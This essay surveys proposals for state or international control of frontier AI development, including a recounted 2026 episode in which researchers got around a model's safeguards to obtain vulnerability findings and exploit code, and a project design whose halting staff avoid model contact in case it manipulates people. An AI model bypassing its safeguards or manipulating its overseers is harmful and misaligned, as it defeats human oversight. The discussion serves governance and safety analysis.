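On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed another voluntary accord. The companies promised strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

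Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). The group thus includes officials from both a regulator of the AI companies and one of their largest customers, the Pentagon. Its stated purpose includes keeping America ahead in AI, which makes it awkward for the group to tell a company to slow down.

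### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the government used a different law to suspend access to a model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few trusted partners. On June 12 the company received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The directive gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

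Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, although the directive did not ban the models outright. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also write the exploit code.

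Having several developers helped Anthropic here. A single project could have shown that its own older models had the same abilities, but only a competitor's model can show that a suspension doesn't keep those abilities from attackers. This account comes mostly from Anthropic, and the government has not published its evidence. According to The Cairo Review, officials may have had secret information about Chinese access to Mythos, though this is unlikely to have been the main reason for the suspension.

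On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", in a letter that Fortune (2026) quoted. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

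Anthropic also made four promises to the government. It will give officials earlier access to important models and their safeguards, notify them promptly of serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary standard for the whole industry. These promises are voluntary too, but Anthropic made them after officials had forced its best product off the market. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

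Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the lack of a clear process set out in law. That objection seems more important for oversight. If officials can stop a model without publishing their reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether they are protecting the public, punishing a company or favouring its rivals. The Cairo Review expects such interventions to push some foreign users towards Chinese open-weight models, which the US government cannot shut down.

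### Government shares in the companies

Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested public stakes in AI companies to Trump in early 2025, well before the idea became popular. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the most ambitious version in June 2026, a bill that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint directors and pay dividends to Americans (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Sanders wants the public to share in the wealth AI creates and the government to be able to block company decisions that could harm people.

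Days later Trump spoke warmly of a "partnership" with the companies. In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was proposing a 5% government stake in each leading company (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). PYMNTS reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake at that point (*Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). On October 1 Trump still said only "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The idea is plausible, since the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies.

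Unlike an owner of shares in one AI company, a government with equal stakes in all of them has no financial reason to care which one wins a customer. If a customer worth $100 million in profit moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, a government that owns half of each company gains $50 million on one stake and loses $50 million on the other. If it owns 5% of each, it gains and loses $5 million.

That could make the race less dangerous. Teams in the race model take fewer risks when they care less about who wins, and a shared owner with enough votes could tell the companies to take more safety precautions. But that owner would gain little when one company exposed another's flaws, and it would have a reason to avoid rules that reduced the dividends it paid to voters.

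The size of the government's stake matters mainly because it determines the government's share of the votes. With 5% of each company, the government would be one shareholder among many, but with half of the votes and seats on every board, it could probably direct them all. They would remain separate companies with their own staff, but would no longer be independent in ownership or in their most important decisions.

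### Command and ownership

Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make a company put federal orders first. The company's rivals stay in business unless the government also uses the Act to take over the supply of chips.

The US government has consolidated an industry before without buying it. In December 1917 it took control of the railroads and ran the competing companies as one national system until March 1920. Shareholders kept their property and received a guaranteed annual payment. But courts can stop a seizure. When President Truman tried to take over the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he could not do so without authority from Congress.

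Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* described something like the railroad arrangement. In "the Project", the leading AI companies, the cloud companies and the government would form a joint venture, perhaps through defence contracts, and the core researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might stay privately owned. Aschenbrenner thought no start-up could protect superintelligence from foreign spies or manage a sudden leap in AI's abilities. He also trusted the constitution, the courts and a military chain of command more than he trusted a company's chief executive.

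The US-China Commission's "Manhattan Project-like program" was less drastic than its name suggests. The commission asked Congress for long-term contracts, funding and priority in obtaining supplies for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Several competing companies could have received this support, so the plan would have sped up the industry without necessarily consolidating it.

Congress has so far treated government ownership of AI development as something to prepare for. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, which the Cairo Review interprets as contingency planning. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, has similar wording and would have the Energy Department draw up options for Congress.

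The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (not the senator) made a quite different proposal in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argued that the government should rescue the two companies if investors gave up on them. The companies might never make lasting profits, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and face free competitors that are only slightly worse. After a rescue, the companies' research could move to national laboratories under Congress's supervision. Public utilities, perhaps owned locally, would run the data centres.

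Schneier and Sanders want public AI to be open about how it works and to serve users instead of advertisers. They also want to stop rival companies from training similar models at great expense. That would save money and energy, but similar models from different companies also let outsiders compare developers and let developers check each other. Google, Meta and xAI would remain private under this plan, so there would still be several developers, at least one of them publicly owned. This mixture might be better for oversight than fully private or fully nationalized development, because regulators could use a public laboratory's published methods as a benchmark for the private companies.

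### Objections to state control

Adam Thierer made the general case against these plans in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that competition reveals which ideas work, while a government that co-owns AI companies has to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. He would deal with AI's harms through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

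This argument is close to Landau's case for trying several strategies at once when nobody knows the right one. It is a good argument against a single project but a weaker one against small public stakes. Thierer groups equity stakes with outright ownership, but a passive 5% holding would not require officials to choose anyone's research methods.

Sacks was more worried about politics. In a post reported in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, he warned that nationalization would hasten a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He said a central government AI could rewrite history, watch Americans on a huge scale and reward them for approved behaviour. He feared officials would turn it against conservatives, but the same concern applies to whoever is out of power.

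Sacks's warning applies most strongly to a single government-controlled project. If one provider supplies nearly everyone's AI, whoever controls it can influence what nearly everyone reads. Having several providers makes that harder, unless the government can give them all the same orders. But private companies could also slant their models, and this would be hard to notice without reporting requirements or outside tests. Sacks's objection therefore supports keeping ownership dispersed, but it isn't a reason to reject requirements to disclose how models behave.

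### What would a takeover cost?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay a fair price for property it takes. Schneier and Sanders recall talk of trillion-dollar valuations when OpenAI and Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in June 2026. At $1 trillion, either company would cost about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. Google DeepMind is part of a much larger company that also runs a search engine, so the government would first have to separate DeepMind from the rest of the company.

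Sanders's bill avoids the purchase price by taking the shares as a tax, but the owners would certainly challenge that in court. Schneier and Sanders's plan, written in August when investors looked nervous, would be cheaper because the government would step in only after a collapse. A collapse looked more likely at OpenAI, whose internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026, than at Anthropic, which was on course in June for its first profitable quarter, according to Lichtenberg.

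A government can buy a company's computers and models, but it cannot make researchers stay. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and accept that some people would leave. Staff could leave quickly, as OpenAI's showed in 2023 when most of them threatened to move to Microsoft. If the government took over every frontier developer at once, researchers would have fewer places to go in the United States. That would help the project keep its staff, but it would also remove the alternative jobs that protect dissenters.

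Nationalization would also make it harder to employ foreign researchers. Under the June directive, foreign employees at Anthropic lost access to a model the company had built. A classified project would have to exclude many foreign researchers permanently or vet them one by one.

All this would take time, because managers would have to combine teams with different software and habits while lawyers argued about the price. The American lead over Chinese developers is only some months, so a difficult merger could use up most of it. People who want AI to advance more slowly may see the delay as a benefit, but it would defeat the purpose for those who want a national project to beat China.

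### Why China steers its developers

The Cairo Review argues that the Chinese government already has so much influence over the country's AI companies that it rarely needs to seize them. For this reason, it considers the assumption American officials sometimes make, that China could seize these companies overnight, partly true but misleading. Companies must register their models. State bodies can review their security, decide which of them get computing power, buy their products and give them informal instructions. The government can also bring companies into national projects through state-owned enterprises without changing who owns them.

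Seizing the companies would also put at risk what makes them useful. They depend on talented young engineers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition between cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. A nationalized laboratory could fall behind if its best people left, even if it had all the chips it wanted. Chinese officials stress pay, recruitment and support for private firms in their planning documents, which shows that they know this. A 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private companies in the economy.

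The Cairo Review expects harsher measures only in exceptional conditions, such as a war over Taiwan, a serious AI accident or an indispensable company resisting instructions. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with stricter licences and closer supervision.

China has several developers that compete for customers and staff but can hardly refuse the government on matters it cares about. This arrangement keeps much of the benefit of trying different methods, and users anywhere can test the models whose weights the companies publish, but it offers much less protection against misuse by the state. A Chinese company that challenged its government in court, as Anthropic challenged the Pentagon, would have little hope of winning.

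The United States has moved somewhat in this direction, and it and China may misread each other. Chinese analysts see Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA as evidence of a state weapons programme, while some Americans regard China's AI companies as already nationalized. The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI developers were deeply involved in the country's military industry. If both governments act on their suspicions, each could push the other towards the state takeover of AI development that it fears.

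### A design for a single government project

Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* is one of the more detailed plans for a US government project, though it takes no position on whether to create one. The project would have to study how hard it is to control AI smarter than people, plan for what happens after it succeeds, and stay ready to give up the race if the work proved too dangerous. The project would also have seven safety features.

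A nationalized project would need reports to reach the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, each time they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list of warning signs. Urgent reports would use a system like CRITIC, which the US government set up in 1959 to speed warnings to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff could also use the formal dissent process.

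**Pauses.** Either technical staff or the president could halt a training run. The person who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Teams would also have to stop at four points: before training, before refining the trained model, before using it inside the project, and before giving it new powers. To continue, they would need to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough.

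Congress would create a civilian board of experts in catastrophic AI risks, with a veto and full access to staff and data centres. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose five members need Senate confirmation and can include no more than three from one party. That board can only advise, whereas the AI board's decisions would be binding. The riskiest steps would need more than a simple majority.

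A special inspector general with technical staff would check whether the safety measures worked. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage and would have no part in deciding whether to proceed.

**Intelligence and crisis planning.** Another office would track China's progress and prepare for crises, including a theft of the model weights, a threat of war and an attempted coup from within the project. Keeping this office separate from the people building the AI would make it harder for them to exaggerate the Chinese threat in order to go faster.

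One of the Energy Department's laboratories would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying a treaty limiting AI, perhaps with controls built into chips. It could work with foreign experts because it wouldn't need the project's secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union ran joint experiments in 1988 on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

The board would limit how much authority AI systems had and how much they sped up research. If AI made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to check it.

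These features would replace some outside checks much better than others:

| Check that consolidation weakens | Replacement in the design | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can refuse a release | The board | Strong on technical safety, but with no say over how the government uses its AI |
| Independent evaluators | The inspector general and the risk team | Better access than any outsider has now, but less independence |
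| Jobs at rivals for dissenters | The dissent process | Useful, but someone who loses still has nowhere to go |
| Rivals that try different methods | Separate teams for different safety methods | Partial, because one management can merge or close them |
| Press and public scrutiny | Inspector general's reports to Congress, without secret material | Weak |
| Comparison with other developers | None | Missing |

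The board is the most valuable feature, but its reliability depends partly on its members making independent mistakes. Suppose it has five members, each with a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a bad safety case. If their mistakes were independent, at least three would accept it about 6% of the time, and at least four about 0.7% of the time. But all five would be reading the same evidence from the same project, and if they always made the same mistakes, the risk would be 20% under any voting rule. Congress could make the board more reliable by giving it engineers to run its own tests.

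A president could also weaken the board by removing its members. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, as perhaps the closest parallel for the board's powers. Trump dismissed one of that commission's members in June 2025. The design deliberately does not address the wider danger of concentrated power.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced AI in time, so a project that followed the rules would probably have to pause. It could pause more easily than a company with domestic rivals. It is much less certain that a government that had set up the project to beat China would let the project's board stop the work.

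### Is consolidation coming anyway?

Alex Karp, who runs the military software company Palantir, has told other technology executives that the government is going to nationalize them. Some people who dislike the idea of a single project still think it is inevitable, and would rather work on designing it well. They have three main reasons.

One is cost, because if each generation of models is much more expensive than the last, only one developer may be able to afford the next. But the arithmetic based on Forethought's analysis showed that a market can support a second developer unless each one's costs exceed half of all revenue. Developers can also share expensive facilities without merging, as they already do by renting computing power from the same cloud companies. The free competitors that worry Schneier and Sanders stay within months of the leaders, which is also evidence against a natural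 monopoly.

Another reason is that AI may start to improve itself so fast that the leading developer pulls away from everyone else. Suppose AI's ability, by some measure, doubles every year. A developer with a three-month lead then has AI about 19% more capable than its rival's. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes its AI eight times as capable.

This is the most serious of the three reasons, because eight times the ability might be enough to win most customers or disable a rival's computers. But the rival would reach the same point three months later if nothing stopped it. Leads also shrink as staff change jobs and competitors learn from each other's products. A runaway leader therefore becomes a single project only if it uses its advantage to shut its rivals out, or if they go out of business for lack of customers. Governments could try to prevent both, for instance by limiting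 how fast developers automate their research, though they might have only weeks to act.

The last reason is that governments won't leave such a powerful technology in private hands. The Cairo Review lists four events that could bring a takeover closer: a model with an obviously dangerous ability, a major advance that officials learned about too late, heavy military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough. It still describes formal nationalization as a last resort in a crisis, and predicts that privately owned companies will come under ever closer supervision.

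Greater state control can leave several developers in place. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Its dispute with Anthropic had also given it a new reason not to depend on one supplier. A government that wants reliable access to AI may prefer to direct several companies rather than depend on one that might fail.

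A crisis could still change that quickly. In the Fable 5 affair, officials had no settled procedure, and a report by one company's researchers led to a worldwide shutdown of another company's product within days of the product's release. A board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes would need an act of Congress, Senate-confirmed members, and engineers who knew the models. Congress could set one up now to oversee several companies, and it would already be operating if a government later merged them.

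## What would an international AI project look like?

Supporters of an international AI project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. The psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus proposed an early version in the New York Times in 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems in AI, and companies spent their money on narrow problems such as placing advertisements. He thought an international laboratory could teach machines to understand what they read, and make the results a public good.

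People have since used the phrase for very different plans. Some, like Marcus, want a public research centre that works alongside the companies. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, complained that earlier proposals dealt only with AI in science and universities. Others want a laboratory that studies and tests the safety of the companies' models. A few want a single organisation that would be the only one in the world allowed to build frontier models.

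Only the plan for a monopoly would consolidate frontier AI development into one project. A research centre would add a developer if it trained frontier models, and a safety laboratory would add an overseer. A politician who endorses a "CERN for AI" may therefore be supporting more developers or just one.

### A public laboratory beside the companies

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a detailed plan for a European research centre. The founding members would be the EU and its close neighbours, plus Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Each country would send a political representative to a governing board. A country's voting power would depend partly on how much it paid, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the director and approve major model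 releases, but would not manage the centre day to day. Companies could advise but not vote.

Two panels of independent experts would audit the laboratory and advise the board. One would publish part of its findings, and managers could not influence what it published. The laboratory would also disclose what its models could do while they were still in training, which companies rarely do today. But nobody outside would formally oversee the board, so the member governments would both own the laboratory and be its main overseers.

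The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once its models became too dangerous to publish, it would license the weights to vetted companies. It would keep the most dangerous models on its own computers and sell access to them. Outsiders would therefore have less freedom to examine more dangerous models.

Petropoulos and colleagues put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, most of it for data centres. That is a large sum for a public laboratory but less than half of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on infrastructure in a single year. The plan relies partly on new methods to make up the difference. If that worked, regulators could compare the companies with a publicly owned developer, and dissenters would have another place to work. If the laboratory stayed well behind the frontier, its staff could still test other developers' models, but regulators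 would learn less from its own practices about what is feasible at the frontier.

The EU has likened one of its AI schemes to CERN, but the scheme would provide shared equipment for many developers, with no joint research programme. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, called a €20 billion plan for AI "gigafactories" "akin to a CERN for AI", as EUbusiness' *EU launches EUR 200m AI investment plan at Paris action summit* (2025) reported. The Decoder's *Europe's €200 billion AI bet signals a new era* reported that the money would equip four computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips, open to all companies.

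A later scheme comes closer to a laboratory. The European Commission announced its Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 and launched it that November (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). France and Germany jointly back it (Centre for Future Generations, *Frontier AI initiative*). In February 2026 the Commission opened a competition to fund one project to train a frontier model (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). It has also gathered advice from experts and plans to rank their recommendations by priority (European Commission, *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*). A critic in Science|Business, in *The European Commission is playing with words*, thinks the scheme falls far short of what Europe needs. It would not close or merge any existing developer, and if the competition succeeded there would be one more developer.

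### A project with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban anyone else from training a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Cloud companies, which already record how much computing their customers use, would enforce the limit. Members would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to non-member countries. *Taking control* (2023) included the same consortium in a wider package of policies against extinction risks.

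The argument for a monopoly is that a model could become dangerous during training, so testing the finished model may be too late. MAGIC would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4. If it succeeded, it would slowly make them more capable, and if it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its first products would probably be scientific, such as new medicines, and all members would share them.

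The limit of 10^24 calculations is low. GPT-4 took about 20 times as many (2 × 10^25), according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). The limit would also have to keep falling as training methods improved. If researchers halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, then after ten years 10^24 calculations would produce a model that would have taken about 10^27 at the start, since 2^10 is roughly 1,000. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time, but this would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban.

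Scientists at MAGIC would find it very hard to dissent. They would work in separate compartments, and the consortium would monitor their private lives. They could go to prison for revealing secrets, and after leaving they could not work on similar AI anywhere else. A scientist who thought managers were ignoring a danger could not tell the public or continue the work at another organisation. Member governments might notice the danger instead, but the proposal doesn't specify how they would vote or who could stop a training run.

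Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories that each choose their own research, which is similar to an idea from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

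The philosopher William MacAskill set out a more precise plan in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively thinks a project run by a group of democracies is the best feasible way to manage the arrival of AGI and superintelligence, whereas Hadshar and Davidson think consolidation would probably do more harm than good. Like them, he worries about bureaucracy and concentrated power, and he wants a good design ready in case a crisis suddenly makes such a project likely.

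The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan would not be a founder, because leaving it out might make China more willing to join. Companies and other countries, including China, could buy shares later.

Members would agree not to train any model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval. This limit is 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's, so companies could still build many smaller models. Members would also accept checks that their AI could not do much to automate AI research. Countries outside the project that respected the limit would get access to the project's AI and a share of the profits. Those that ignored it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

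The project would pay one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work. It would fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, which MacAskill accepts in return for a lead big enough to allow pauses at critical moments.

Several safeguards would make it harder for the United States to seize the project after it had built AGI. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries. The model weights would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders (six if there were nine) would have to agree before anyone could unlock them. This would mainly protect stored copies. Chips normally need unlocked weights to run a model, so a government that took over a working data centre might be able to copy them.

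The leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches in the data centres. MacAskill doesn't specify whether one government could use them alone. If each of the nine governments had a 5% chance of doing so without good reason in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. If three governments had to act together, the chance would fall below 1%. But the United States could then make the switches useless by winning over or intimidating six of the other eight governments, instead of all eight.

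### Who could pass or block a decision?

Votes would be proportional to ownership. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries in good standing and sell the remaining 23% in stages. A simple majority would decide ordinary matters. Major decisions, such as releasing a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

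The United States would have 52% of the votes only if every share carried a vote. Companies that bought shares could not vote, nobody can vote with shares the project has not yet sold, and the plan leaves unclear whether the reserved shares would vote. Let V be the number of shares out of 100 that do carry votes. The United States has two-thirds of the votes on its own if

52 / V ≥ 2/3

which is true whenever V is 78 or less.

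| Shares that carry votes | V | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' shares only | 67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' and reserved shares | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Founders' shares and the 23, all sold to countries | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| All shares | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |

The United States would begin with two-thirds of the votes whether or not the reserved shares voted. It would keep that majority until other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 shares for sale, or more than one if the reserved shares voted. It would keep its two-thirds if companies bought all 23.

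The founders' rule would then be the only real check. The United States would need five of the other eight founders to agree, so any four of them could block it. But MacAskill's draft treaty leaves this rule out, so the United States could choose the contractor, release a model's weights and even amend the treaty on its own. The omission looks unintentional.

Blocking the United States would be difficult even if every share were voted. Its opponents would need more than 33.3 votes, and the countries outside the founding group would have only 33 in total, so they would need help from at least one other founder. The other members could never pass anything without the United States, because they would have at most 48 votes.

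The treaty's list of major decisions does not include starting a training run. A general safety policy for development would need two-thirds of the votes, but within that policy the United States could presumably decide alone when to train the next model.

### What does Intelsat's history support?

Intelsat let the United States share control of an important technology with its allies without giving up the lead. MacAskill and Hadshar recount its history in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1962, Congress created a private company by law, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European nations signed interim agreements in 1964. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the world by 1969.

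Intelsat's voting rule avoided the problem in the AGI plan. The United States started with 60.1% of the votes (other rules in the agreement suggest nearer 61%) and could never fall below 50.5%. For 14 kinds of important decision, it needed its own votes plus another 12.5%, so it needed some European support however large its own share was. On budgets, contracts and some other matters, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

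The other members accepted American dominance partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capped the American share of votes at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. MacAskill proposes a similar renegotiation within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. But everyone in the 1960s expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought recognises that a country that controlled AGI might become more dominant over time and have less reason to keep its promise.

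Intelsat is weaker evidence that countries would accept a monopoly on AGI. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, and the Soviet Union launched a rival network in 1971, though it stayed small. American officials also believed that the alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly run by the telephone company AT&T. AGI could be used to overthrow a government, which a telephone satellite could not. Unlike Intelsat, an AGI project would also replace several competing developers, so outsiders could no longer compare them.

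### Allies who advise, and companies that merge in stages

Belfield would give allies less formal power than MacAskill would. Under Belfield's plan, the United States, its allies and private companies would pay for a joint project on American soil. The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the others. They could influence it either by objecting or by leaving and taking their money, researchers and chip-making equipment with them.

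That threat would be strongest when the project needed something new, because an ally can refuse to supply the next generation of chips but can't easily take back those it has already delivered. Under Belfield's plan, the partners would begin with a pilot and decide every year or two whether to fund a larger computing cluster, which would give allies regular opportunities to make the threat.

If the pilot went well, the project would absorb the remaining private and national efforts. Belfield would not ban them, but chipmakers would sell their best chips first, and perhaps only, to the project, which would pass them on once it had newer ones. Companies could continue to train models about a generation behind, which would preserve some comparison between developers, though not at the frontier. At the end, the partners might negotiate agreements with adversaries.

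Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are judgments, and Belfield notes that the field has no consensus on them. An allied project would still have more overseers than a purely American one. Anyone secretly planning to misuse its AI would have to hide the plan from several governments, each with its own parliament, courts and newspapers.

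In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, describes a growing group of companies and countries that would merge their work in stages. They would first develop secure chips and data centres, aiming for the highest of RAND's five security levels. They would then work together on safety, test each other's models and agree on rules for building more capable ones. After those steps, they would combine their chips and research secrets to build AI far more capable than people, and then share the benefits widely.

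A large advantage of this order is that the first two stages don't require a merger. If the members stopped there, several companies would remain, with better security and testing by rivals before release. The first stage could take years, because the leading companies are only around RAND's third level. They might keep building more capable models in the meantime, since Brundage doesn't propose to stop them.

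Brundage thinks an international project could bring the technology together while keeping power over it dispersed. The most important decisions would need approval from more parties, and randomly chosen citizens might make some of them because they would have no company or country to favour. Brundage concedes that the project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, and wants a plan to close it if it does. The answer to mistrust between the United States and China is also incomplete, and depends on better ways to verify agreements.

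### Shares for the world instead of a treaty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need a new organisation. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that ordinary companies should build AGI under government regulation, and that people and governments worldwide should be able to buy shares in these companies. The host government would promise not to seize the companies. Rival countries could share in the profits and vote as shareholders, which might make them somewhat less desperate to race.

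Bostrom argues that this would be more equal than an American government project. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has everything. For global wealth it is about 0.89, and Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If a fraction f of the world's people have equal stakes in a project and everyone else has nothing, the coefficient is

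G = 1 − f

Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a project that belonged equally to all of them would score 0.96.

The comparison is less informative about an allied project. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9% of the world's people. If those people held equal stakes and everyone else held none, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.91, much the same as for share ownership. The Gini figures also measure who owns shares, which can differ greatly from who controls the company. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, some shares have one vote each and others have 1,000. If only these two types existed, investors with about 0.1% of all the shares could hold half of the votes. Bostrom also wants votes to be widely spread, but would allow founders special shares.

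Selling shares to the public helps overseers in some ways that managers may dislike. Bostrom lists disclosure rules, extra scrutiny and whistleblower provisions among the reasons AI companies have stayed private. Independent owners can also help a company resist a government, as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon. But some protections for investors could obstruct legitimate public control. For example, Bostrom suggests placing data centres abroad and giving foreign governments keys that could jointly switch off American data centres if Washington broke its promises.

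Bostrom takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. Competition should bring faster progress and lower prices if AGI is much like earlier technologies, but a single company with a large lead would find it easier to pause if AGI could escape human control. The US government could create such a company by licensing only one developer, restricting rivals' access to chips and allowing mergers. Open investment is therefore compatible with either one company or several. Open investment in several companies is close to what exists now, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since moved towards selling shares to the public.

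### Delay, secrecy and the place of China

International projects are usually slow to set up. Intelsat was exceptionally quick, but its interim agreements still came two years after the American law, and the permanent ones took almost nine more. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) gives an estimate that American AI models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. Members that stopped developing AI during two years of negotiations could lose that lead, but if they continued, they might reach AGI before the project opened. MacAskill's answer is to start with a few allies and leave the hardest questions for later.

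Secrets are harder to keep in a project with more member countries. Bostrom asks how a project could prevent espionage if it hired people from nearly 200 countries, some perhaps with diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Most members would then be overseers in name, but they would have to trust reports from a laboratory they could not enter and could see little more than the public does.

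The most serious difficulty is China. MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group because he assumes the United States would not accept it. China could buy shares later, but even if it bought all 23 on offer, it would have at most about 26% of the votes, with the founders holding the rest, and could not block a major decision. Joining would mean giving up independent frontier development for a minority stake in a project led by its main rival.

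The Soviet Union also stayed out of Intelsat, but it was well behind in communications satellites and had less need for an international network. China, by contrast, has several capable AI developers and good reason to fear American superintelligence. Belfield expects an allied project to frighten China less than an American one, because the United States would find it harder to hide plans for a surprise attack from its partners. That is plausible, but China might equally see a coalition that controls the supply of chips as a greater threat than one country.

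A project that included China from the start would have a better claim to a worldwide monopoly, but it would also need both governments to close or hand over their leading developers. Bostrom considers this a remote prospect and notes that a joint laboratory would not by itself stop anyone from building AI elsewhere.

### Inspectors instead of a project

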